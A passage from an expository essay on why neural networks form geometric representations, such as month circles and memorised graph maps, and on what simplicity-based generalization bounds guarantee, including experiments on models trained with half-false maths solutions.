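| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The cosine and sine waves with one cycle per year give each month two coordinates, which place the months on a circle in calendar order, even though nothing in the loss specifically favors a circle. The faster waves bend this circle into additional dimensions.

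In Wikipedia text, the entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between the months and fell roughly exponentially as that interval grew. Historical years followed a similar rule, but they don't repeat in a cycle as months do, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year from a few leading directions, and why each additional wave makes the reading more precise. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and in large language models.

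The match suggests that simple word statistics shape language models too, although the proof covers only word embeddings. A fixed table also leaves out context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when a prompt made clear that it was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The theory also doesn't directly cover the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they are not words that occur near each other.

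### When the months never occur together

The circle does not depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of 25,000 words and deleted every entry that linked one month to another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The analysis left out May.

Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly changes the leading waves.

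Word analogies are similarly robust. In many embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this from a model in which yes-or-no attributes, such as being royal or female, affect which words occur together. The model also explains why the analogy still holds when researchers remove all the word pairs with that relation from the text.

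However, the circle survives the deletion partly because of the data and partly because the embeddings have too few dimensions to copy the whole table. With one dimension per word, the dot products could match every entry, including the deleted ones, and the gap would reappear in the embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings keep the broad patterns and fill the gap.

### What the data leave open

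The two views are compatible if the data supply the patterns and a limit or penalty determines how many the network keeps. Suppose we train embeddings on the invented table of months, with a loss of a quarter of the total squared error and a weight decay penalty of α/2 times the sum of squared weights. The best solution takes its patterns, including the circle, from the table, but it lowers every eigenvalue by α and drops any pattern whose eigenvalue is below α. With α = 0.5, the waves with one, two and three cycles survive. With α = 1, only the circle is left, and with α = 2 it disappears too.

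But the data alone do not determine even this simple geometry. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is part of the context. The loss depends only on dot products between vectors from the two sets, so word2vec has the same freedom as the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Stretching one set along some direction and shrinking the other to match can turn the circle of months into a thin ellipse without changing any of these dot products.

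Karkada and colleagues removed this freedom in their 2025 analysis by using one set of vectors for both roles, which allows only rotations and reflections. When the two sets are separate, small starting weights or weight decay can keep them balanced. To explain why the months lie on a circle rather than an ellipse, we therefore need a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.

### One direction for one concept

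Language models often represent a yes-or-no concept as a single direction, so "king" differs from "queen" in roughly the same way as "man" differs from "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces this partly to the data and partly to gradient descent.

In their model of text, a prompt determines some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. The full combination of concepts determines the next token.

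A language model computes a vector *f* for the prompt and has a vector *g* for each possible next token. The log odds of "king" against "queen" are the dot product of *f* with g(king) − g(queen). Suppose the odds of male against female are the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, and in every prompt that leaves gender open. Then *f* must have the same dot product with g(king) − g(queen) as with g(man) − g(woman). The two differences are therefore equal along every direction that the vectors of these prompts span.

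Real text rarely has such constant odds, and in simulations the directions also lined up when the concepts depended on one another in random ways. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider prompts that determine the next word's gender. A word of the wrong gender then has zero probability, so the model can always lower the loss by raising the right word's score further above the wrong word's. If the prompt vectors stay fixed, gradient descent gradually turns all the male–female differences towards the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt by the widest margin. This direction also achieves a given separation with the smallest weights.

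The data thus supply the concept, and a bias in training that the loss doesn't specify helps to give it a single direction. The proof covers only a simplified part of training in which the prompt vectors stay fixed, whereas in a real model they change too. Jiang and colleagues also confirmed some of their predictions in Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly describes concepts as principal components of the statistics of the training data.

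### A memorised graph stored as a map

If limited capacity determines which patterns a network keeps, the network should be less likely to form an organised representation when it has capacity to spare and the data contain nothing to compress. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*.

The researchers used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node. The network memorised the graph one edge at a time, by learning to predict a neighbour of each node. They also trained it to predict the first node on a path from the last, using three-quarters of the paths, and tested it on the rest, of which it had seen only single edges. The paths had up to ten steps and the graphs up to 50,000 nodes. In some of these tests, transformers predicted the first node correctly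 every time.

A network could store the edges in a lookup table, with an arbitrary vector for each node. To find the first node, it would then have to look up one neighbour after another, without feedback on the intermediate steps. This is very hard to learn by gradient descent, because a procedure that gets most steps right usually scores no better than one that gets them all wrong. When the researchers froze the node vectors, which forces the network to use a lookup table, it failed.

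The successful networks had instead arranged the nodes in something like a map, in which nodes on the same path had similar vectors. The network could therefore find the first node in one step by choosing the candidate whose vector was most similar to the last node's. The researchers tested four possible reasons for this arrangement.

| Possible reason for the map | What the experiments and calculations showed |
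|---|---|
| Finding paths rewards it | It also formed in networks trained only on single edges |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | Small networks with frozen node vectors could learn the edges by lookup, and maps also formed in wide networks without weight decay |
| Gradient descent finds it sooner | On a tiny graph, a lookup table formed in 2 steps and a map in about 100 |
| It needs fewer bits or smaller weights | For sparse graphs such as this one, a lookup table needs at most twice as much of either |

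The fourth result follows from the shape of the graph. It has 10,001 nodes and 10,000 edges, so listing the edges takes about as much space as describing the nodes. The map could still be up to twice as compact as the list. The two take equal space if the network has separate input and output vectors or stores each edge in only one direction, so these cases are the best evidence against the compression explanation. With separate vectors, though, the map can take a less familiar form, in which neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together.

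To find out where the map comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a two-layer model that cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Its node vectors lined up with the graph's leading eigenvectors, which are patterns whose values change slowly from one node to the next. These patterns also describe which nodes are connected at longer distances. Taking five steps through the graph raises each eigenvalue to the fifth power, so a pattern with an eigenvalue of 2 becomes 32 times as strong as one with an eigenvalue of 1. A network that keeps mainly the leading patterns therefore has information about distant nodes, even though it trained only on neighbours.

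The model kept only a few of these patterns, although it had more dimensions (100) than the graph had nodes and no penalty on its weights. During training, the weaker patterns faded from the node vectors, and the gradient along the remaining ones shrank towards zero. Gradient descent can therefore favour the strongest patterns in the data even when the model has enough dimensions for the others.

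The two-layer model cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so it does not explain why deeper networks replace the table with a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this question open but allow that a subtler form of economy, such as a flatter loss around the solution, might answer it. We could test this by comparing the learning coefficient λ of the table and the map. The experiments used artificial graphs and small to medium-sized networks, so the results may not extend to facts in ordinary text.

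### Agreement between models

If the data determine representations, then different networks that learn about the same world should come to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that this is happening, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. They proposed that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and gave three possible causes:

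- The more tasks and data a network has to handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

The first cause fits the data view, and the third is a form of simplicity bias. All of the causes should strengthen as models and datasets grow, so we cannot tell which is responsible from a rise in similarity with scale.

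Huh and colleagues measured similarity using pictures paired with captions. For each pair, they found the *k* pictures that a vision model represents most similarly to the picture, and the *k* captions that a language model represents most similarly to the caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs. If *k* is 10, a pair with two matching neighbours scores 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average (10/1,023).

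Better language models were more similar to vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. However, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which is well above chance but means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours match. Huh and colleagues say they do not know whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

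Huh and colleagues also use co-occurrence to explain why images and text might lead to the same representation. In a world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur near each other exactly as often as their descriptions do. If a learner makes the similarity of two items match the logarithm of how much more often than chance they occur together, it learns the same similarities from either source. With real data, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from text and from which colours occur together in photographs, and it resembled human colour perception.

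Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and pictures can't fully convey some ideas, such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the similarity between image and language models to be limited by the information that pictures and text share. When they compared short and detailed captions of the same pictures, similarity scores were higher for the detailed ones. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the text. Huh and colleagues also note that AI researchers tend to build similar systems, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to reality.

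### Correcting for chance

Some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. First, measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give higher scores by chance when the number of dimensions is larger relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

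Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture and recalculating the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. For example, a score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for a common measure of overall geometry. The correction reduced it to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Larger models therefore increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but there is little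 evidence that they agree on the distances. The main result of Huh and colleagues still holds because they used nearest neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues do not know why models agree on neighbours and not on the wider geometry.

Architecture can also affect agreement. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports on models trained to predict what happens next in five simulated control tasks, using different pretrained image networks as input. Models with transformer-based image networks became more alike, while the one with a ResNet, an older design, diverged from them. If the data alone fixed the representation, the design should not matter. However, the image networks stayed frozen during this training, so some of the difference may come from how each was pretrained.

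A high similarity score also does not establish what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies a problem from the philosophy of mind. A pattern of activity that occurs for dogs, and also for foxes at dusk, may represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it may represent "dog or fox at dusk". Two models with the same pattern would match perfectly under either interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are becoming similar but argues that their representations cannot converge on the probability of events in the world, because that probability is not itself a representation.

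### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives a more precise account of what different learners might share. It holds that the world itself favours certain summaries, so very different learners should arrive at the same ones. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell define such a summary mathematically. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a summary S is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

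- Mediation: once we know S, knowing X₁ does not help us predict X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out S from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose *s*, *a* and *b* are independent coin tosses, X₁ consists of *s* and *a*, and X₂ consists of *s* and *b*. Then *s* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Keeping both *s* and *a* would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because we cannot recover *a* from X₂. Keeping nothing would satisfy redundancy but not mediation, because X₁ would still help us predict X₂. Every summary that mediates has to include *s*, and every redundant summary contains nothing beyond *s*. So if two learners make the same predictions and each uses a natural latent, we can calculate either learner's summary from the other's. *Natural Latents* proves that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind.

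This theory also combines the structure of the data with pressure to compress. The variable *s* comes from the world, and a system that must predict X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel benefits from dropping *a*. A system that must cope with losing any single input benefits from relying on redundant information. The paper offers these arguments as intuitions and does not prove that gradient descent finds natural latents.

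The time of year is roughly a natural latent for seasonal words. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, these words occur independently once we know the time of year, and we can recover the order of the months from words other than the names of months. But we can rarely tell the season from a single word, so redundancy holds only for large groups of words.

Some observations have no exact natural latent. If X₁ is a coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the only summary we can recover with certainty from either one alone is a constant, which does not mediate between them because it leaves them correlated. We therefore need evidence to tell how many human concepts come close enough to meeting the two conditions.

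### Same picture, different mechanisms

Kumar and colleagues describe networks that draw the same picture of a skull with different mechanisms, a counterexample to the strongest form of the data view. They call the disorder inside the gradient-trained network a fractured, entangled representation.

Large models differ from these networks in ways that could reduce fracturing. A network trained to draw only one skull has no second picture for which a shared mechanism for symmetry would help. A language model's training data contains the same distinction in a huge number of contexts. According to the first cause that Huh and colleagues propose, this leaves fewer representations that work. But a network can still fit varied data with several partial mechanisms if each works well enough in its own contexts.

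Agreement between models does not rule out fracturing either. If we duplicate every unit in a layer and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, the output stays the same, every dot product between two representations doubles, and every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. The similarity score of Huh and colleagues is therefore the same whether the network has one copy of a mechanism or two. To find fractures in a large model, researchers would have to alter a mechanism in one context and check whether the same regularity changes in other contexts.

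The skull networks also differed in both search method and history. The Picbreeder network's ancestors had drawn a series of other pictures before the skull, so its tidier organisation could come from evolutionary search or from this varied history.

### Changing the data or the pressure

Researchers could separate these causes by using gradient descent to train one network on the Picbreeder lineage's pictures, in order, and using evolutionary search to evolve another directly toward the skull. If the first network is tidy and the second is fractured, the history of pictures matters more than the search method. The opposite result would suggest that the search method matters more.

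We could edit how the months appear in the text while keeping the network's width, weight decay and training time the same. If we replaced each occurrence of a month name with a month chosen at random, the circle should disappear. If we swapped "April" and "October" throughout the text, the circle should remain, with those two months swapped. We could also edit the text so that odd-numbered months appeared mainly near one another and near the same seasonal words, and likewise for even-numbered months. The wave with six cycles per year should then become the strongest, and the months should fall into two groups.

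We could then keep the original text and vary the network's width and weight decay. If the patterns come from the data and capacity determines how many the network keeps, then as we narrow the network or strengthen the weight decay, the fastest waves should disappear first and the circle last. The most informative case is a very wide network without weight decay. If a shortage of dimensions causes the circle, the months should spread out into separate directions in that network. If the circle remains, as the map did in the wide networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the shortage cannot be the cause.

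## What a preference for simplicity guarantees about outputs

A language model may arrange the months in a circle because of its training text, its limited dimensions, or both, and still give wrong answers about months. Simplicity would matter for outputs if simpler models were more likely to be right. Some results in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learned rules work on new data, seem to show that they are. These results set an upper limit on a model's error on new examples, based on its training error and the length of its description. Researchers often link them to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses.

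### The Occam bound

Suppose we first choose a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, and then draw *n* training examples independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model *h* satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The true error is the share of new examples from the same source that the model would get wrong, and the training error is the share it gets wrong among the *n* training examples. |h| is the number of bits in the model's code. δ, often set to 0.05, is the risk we accept of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The square root is the largest gap the bound allows between the two errors.

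The bound comes from dividing δ among the models. For one model chosen in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner chooses from many models, and one of them may fit the training examples by luck. We therefore allow each model a failure probability of only δ × 2^(−|h|). If no model's code is the beginning of another's, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. With δ = 0.05, a 10-bit model has a share of about one in 20,000 and a 20-bit model about one in 21 million, so ε is larger for the longer model.

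These are the gaps for a million examples and δ = 0.05:

| Length of description (bits) | Bits per example | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.59 |

The last row is useless for a yes-or-no task, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. Requiring more certainty barely widens the gap. For a 10,000-bit description, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds less than 0.0001. For all but the shortest descriptions, the gap depends almost entirely on the number of bits per example.

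Ordinary networks do badly by this standard. Blier and Ollivier's compressed MNIST network still took more than 400,000 bits to describe, for 60,000 training images. The bound on the gap is then about 1.5, which guarantees nothing because error rates cannot exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would require describing the network in about 1,700 bits.

The bound also fails if we choose the code after seeing the data. Suppose the labels are a million coin tosses. A model that lists them makes no training errors but is wrong about half of all new examples. Except by extraordinary luck, the list takes about a million bits in any code chosen beforehand, so the bound on the model's error is 0.59, which is correct. If we look at the labels first and then give this list a one-bit name, the formula gives a bound of about 0.001, far below the model's actual error.

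Apart from this, we can choose any code, including one that gives short descriptions to models most people would find bizarre. In the bound, a short description means only that we favoured the model before seeing the data.

### Bounds for language models

The simple version of the bound does not apply directly to language models, because a model's loss on a token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text depend on one another. One solution is to treat each whole document as an example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first bounds of this kind that were better than guessing, for models the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. The larger models had better bounds, and the paper argues that this disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data.

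However, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so such bounds require extreme compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the compressed models produced ungrammatical text. The paper treats each token, rather than each document, as an example, which provides far more examples, and reports informative bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

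When the bound treats tokens as examples, it limits the average loss we would see if we kept every context in the training text and redrew only the next token from the same source. This rules out a model that has only memorised which token happened to come next. The bound does not limit the loss on new documents, because it covers only contexts from the training text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Their measure of complexity is approximately

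C = (parameters / training tokens) × bits per parameter × ln 2

Finzi and colleagues consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the best performance for a fixed amount of computation. If we round each parameter to 3 bits, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap then has four parts, which they measure in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Part of the gap | Approximate size (nats per token) |
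|---|---|
| Describing the model: C × ln 50,000 | 1.2 |
| Smoothing the predictions: √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Extra loss from rounding the parameters | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

Smoothing mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, so that no token can produce an enormous loss. The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound allows a loss of up to 3.8. This is informative, because uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.8. But it is loose, because a loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing between about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing between about 45. The bound applies to the smoothed and rounded model rather than the original.

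If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, larger models have smaller generalization gaps, because their loss varies less and rounding their parameters raises it less. Finzi and colleagues studied this in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They also argue that the information a model stores grows more slowly than its number of parameters. These results are good evidence that large models learn more than a list of their training tokens. But they concern the probability a model assigns to text, and a false sentence can have a high probability.

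### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

The Occam bound holds for any code, so it doesn't justify preferring rules we would ordinarily call simple. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) defends a more limited preference for simple classes of rules, rather than simple single rules.

The argument measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take rules of the form "yes if the number is above *t*". For any one number, some rule gives "yes" and another gives "no". But for two numbers, no such rule gives "yes" to the smaller and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if the number is between *s* and *t*" can label two numbers in every way but not three, so their VC dimension is 2. The argument has five steps:

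1. We can treat our problem as learning from independent examples that come from one unknown source, and we already know something about which rules are plausible.
2. Relative to that knowledge, a method is good if it reliably finds almost the best rule in the class, whatever the source. For any ε and δ, some number of examples must be enough to bring its error within ε of the best rule's with probability at least 1 − δ.
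3. A method with this guarantee exists exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².
4. A class with a low VC dimension is simple in a reasonable sense, because it can fit fewer patterns.
5. We should therefore express what we know as a simple class, as far as our knowledge allows.

Step 3 is a theorem. With δ = 0.05, it implies that a class with a VC dimension of 100 needs about eight times as many examples as one with a VC dimension of 10. The argument supports simplicity as a means to a guarantee and does not assume that the truth is simple.

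Step 4 is easier to dispute. We can specify a sine curve with a single number, but the class of all sine curves can fit any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg replies that there are several reasonable notions of simplicity, and that the VC dimension at least doesn't depend on how we describe the rules. But by this measure, a class of two very long and strange formulas also counts as simple. The argument gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two formulas.

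The condition in step 5, "as far as our knowledge allows", is essential because a class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0 but leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is also relative to the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong in 40 per cent of cases, a good method will reliably find one that is wrong in about 40 per cent.

Including every possible rule doesn't avoid this, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, networks saw 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Of all the functions that fit those 64 inputs, exactly half give "true" for any particular unseen input. Averaged over all these functions, every method therefore gets half of the unseen inputs right, whether it prefers simple functions, complex ones or neither. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) note that neural networks succeed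 only on a tiny, simple minority of such functions. For them, the main question for AI is therefore why the data we care about are so simple.

### Trading fit for simplicity

The 2024 argument applies poorly to deep learning, where researchers usually start with very rich classes of rules. Sterkenburg extends the argument to such classes in a preliminary paper from October 2025, which has the same main title and the subtitle *Regularization*. Regularisation means choosing a rule by its training error plus a penalty for complexity.

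We first divide the rich class into a sequence of subclasses that each have a finite VC dimension. For curves, these could be straight lines, then quadratic curves, and so on. We also give each subclass a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then we choose the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty roughly proportional to

√((VC dimension of its subclass + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

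This method guarantees that the chosen rule's training error is probably close to its true error, within a margin that depends on the rule's subclass. It also guarantees that the chosen rule's true error is probably close to that of the best rule in the entire class, within a margin that depends on the best rule's subclass. If the entire class has infinite VC dimension, choosing the rule with the lowest training error provides neither guarantee. To get them for a very rich class, we have to accept a somewhat worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler rule.

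The second guarantee is stronger when the best rule is in an early subclass, so the argument may seem to assume after all that the world is simple. The philosopher John Norton, whose work Sterkenburg discusses, holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for facts about the subject being studied.

Sterkenburg replies that the penalty can make the margin much smaller and, at worst, only slightly larger. Suppose there are 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, and δ is 0.05. Compared with using the entire class without a penalty, the margin is about 44 per cent smaller if the best rule is in the 25th subclass, and only 2 per cent larger if it is in the 100th. We can also tell if the sequence suits the problem badly, because the chosen rule will then have a high training error or come from a late subclass, and we can start again with a different sequence.

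This is a good argument for using some penalty, but not for any particular one. Any sequence of subclasses we fix before seeing the data has the same kind of guarantee. If we put each model in its own subclass and give it a weight of 2^(−|h|), we get essentially the Occam bound. All subclasses then have the same VC dimension, so the bound differs between models only because of the weights we chose. Sterkenburg therefore does not base the case for simplicity on description length. He also leaves open how the argument relates to deep networks that generalise well without any explicit penalty.

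### Would complex hypotheses do just as well?

A related dispute concerns Occam algorithms, which a group of computer scientists introduced in 1987. Such an algorithm finds a hypothesis that fits all *m* training examples and is not much longer than the true rule. If the true rule has a length of ℓ bits, the hypothesis may have at most

ℓ^c × m^α

bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The algorithm must also run in a reasonable time. Suppose ℓ is 100, c is 1 and α is 0.5. With a million examples, the hypothesis may have up to 100,000 bits, or 0.1 per example. With 100 million examples, it may have up to a million bits, or 0.01 per example. The hypothesis therefore has to compress the labels more and more, and the 1987 paper proved that its predictions become reliable.

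In 2020, Daniel Herrmann objected that the proof depends only on how many hypotheses the algorithm considers. There are at most about 2^(k+1) hypotheses of up to *k* bits, which limits the risk that one of them fits by luck, but an equally large set of very complex hypotheses would carry the same risk. Herrmann therefore described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learns just as well. Judea Pearl made much the same point in 1978, writing that an arbitrary set of the same size would have given identical results.

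Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined in general, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions, in which case there is no longest one. They also point out that a small set is useful only if it contains the true rule or something close to it. Herrmann had argued that Occam algorithms rest on the same unstated assumption, but the limit ℓ^c × m^α is never below ℓ, so their set always includes the true rule. An arbitrary set of complex hypotheses might leave it out, and to avoid this we would need to know something about the rule in advance.

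Even so, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms do not show simpler hypotheses to be more credible. They see starting with short descriptions and gradually allowing longer ones as a practical way to search when we know little about the answer. They acknowledge that another ordering of the hypotheses could serve the same purpose, as long as it has a starting point. They also cite a proof that, for many classes, an Occam algorithm exists whenever any efficient learning method does. This proof supports the search strategy but doesn't show that an Occam algorithm is better than the alternatives.

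The reply is convincing about the algorithm, but a rule's length still depends on the language. If the language is poorly suited to the problem, the search may need far more data to find the true rule, and we cannot use the theory to determine beforehand which language suits the problem.

### What an average error rate leaves out

Suppose a model makes no training errors and the Occam bound limits its true error to 6 per cent. This is an average over all inputs, and the errors may be concentrated in one group. If 6 per cent of patients have a certain condition, a diagnostic model could be wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, and the bound would still hold. The 95 per cent confidence describes how often the bound would hold if we repeatedly drew new training sets, not how likely a single output is to be correct.

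The bound also requires new examples to come from the same source as the training examples. A classifier that identifies water birds by the background can have a shorter description than one that looks at the bird, and therefore a tighter guarantee. That guarantee no longer applies when the photographs come from a different source.

The bound also doesn't show which concepts a model uses, because networks with different intermediate steps can make exactly the same errors. A code for the weights may give two such networks different lengths, and therefore different bounds, but neither bound identifies the concepts its network uses.

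In these results, an error is a mismatch between the model's output and the label or text the source would supply. If the source is often wrong, a model can have a low error by repeating the source's mistakes.

### Training text that is half false

A preference for simplicity might still favour the truth if true statements fit together and false ones do not. In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training transformers on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

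In one version, the errors were random. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* equals 2*x* + 15, but the incorrect solution might end with 2*x* + 11. In the other version, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type followed a single false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5. The description-length principle suggests that random errors should be at a disadvantage, because a model has to store them one by one, whereas one short rule produces all the correct answers. A consistent false rule can be about as short as the correct one, so it should have no disadvantage.

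Researchers often measure such a preference by comparing the correct answer with one incorrect answer. This can be misleading. Suppose a model has no preference, so it gives half of the probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over ten possible errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any particular error. Krestnikov therefore compared it with every error that the program generating the problems could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

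share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that simply reproduces how often correct and incorrect solutions occur in training has a share of exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors can take. Only a share above 50 per cent is evidence of a preference for the correct answer. The table shows results for four model sizes, each averaged over four training runs.

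| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats one error | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Every model strongly prefers the correct answer to a random error by the usual measure, but only the largest does so by the share, and only modestly. The smaller models' low shares do not show that they prefer errors, because small models also give some probability to answers they have never seen. In a related test with no false solutions in the training data, the share should be 100 per cent, but it was only 64.1 per cent for the smallest model and 99.7 per cent for the largest.

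None of the models preferred the correct answer to the single false rule. Their shares were slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. For solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

In a second set of problems, each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The share against random errors was already 57.6 per cent at 12 million parameters and was 59.4 per cent at 86 million, so the size at which the preference appears depends on the data. The preference persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model had a share of 36.1 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a model with no preference.

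### Two tests of compression that failed

These results fit the idea that models favour whatever is easier to compress, but they do not establish it. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test the idea more directly. One replaced the single false rule with up to ten and chose one at random for each problem. The other used one false rule for multiplication, which adds a number from a fixed table to the correct product. The table had between 1 and 64 entries, and a larger table made the rule longer to describe. If models disfavour longer descriptions, the share of the correct answer should rise as rules or table entries are added.

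| Change in the false solutions | Score against one error | Share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 rule to 10 (3.5 million parameters) | from 47.0% to 90.1% | from 47.9% to 38.7% |
| From 1 table entry to 64 (86 million parameters) | from 55.6% to 71.8% | from 55.6% to 51.3% |

The scores against one error rose sharply because the models spread their probability over more errors, but the share did not rise. Both experiments therefore became negative controls, which show how large an effect the usual measure can produce on its own. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the description length of the false rule, and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

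The second experiment also has an exception to the main result. With one table entry, the false rule always adds the same number to the product, so it is short and consistent. But the correct answer had a share of 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result, so training may sometimes disfavour a consistent false rule.

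### When a model can predict the error

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. The share always compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters on problems it had not seen in training:

| How the program chose the error | Share of the correct answer |
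|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the model never learned to use | 54.8% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the errors did not follow a pattern the model could learn. The results for random errors and for the one-digit pattern were each similar across models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

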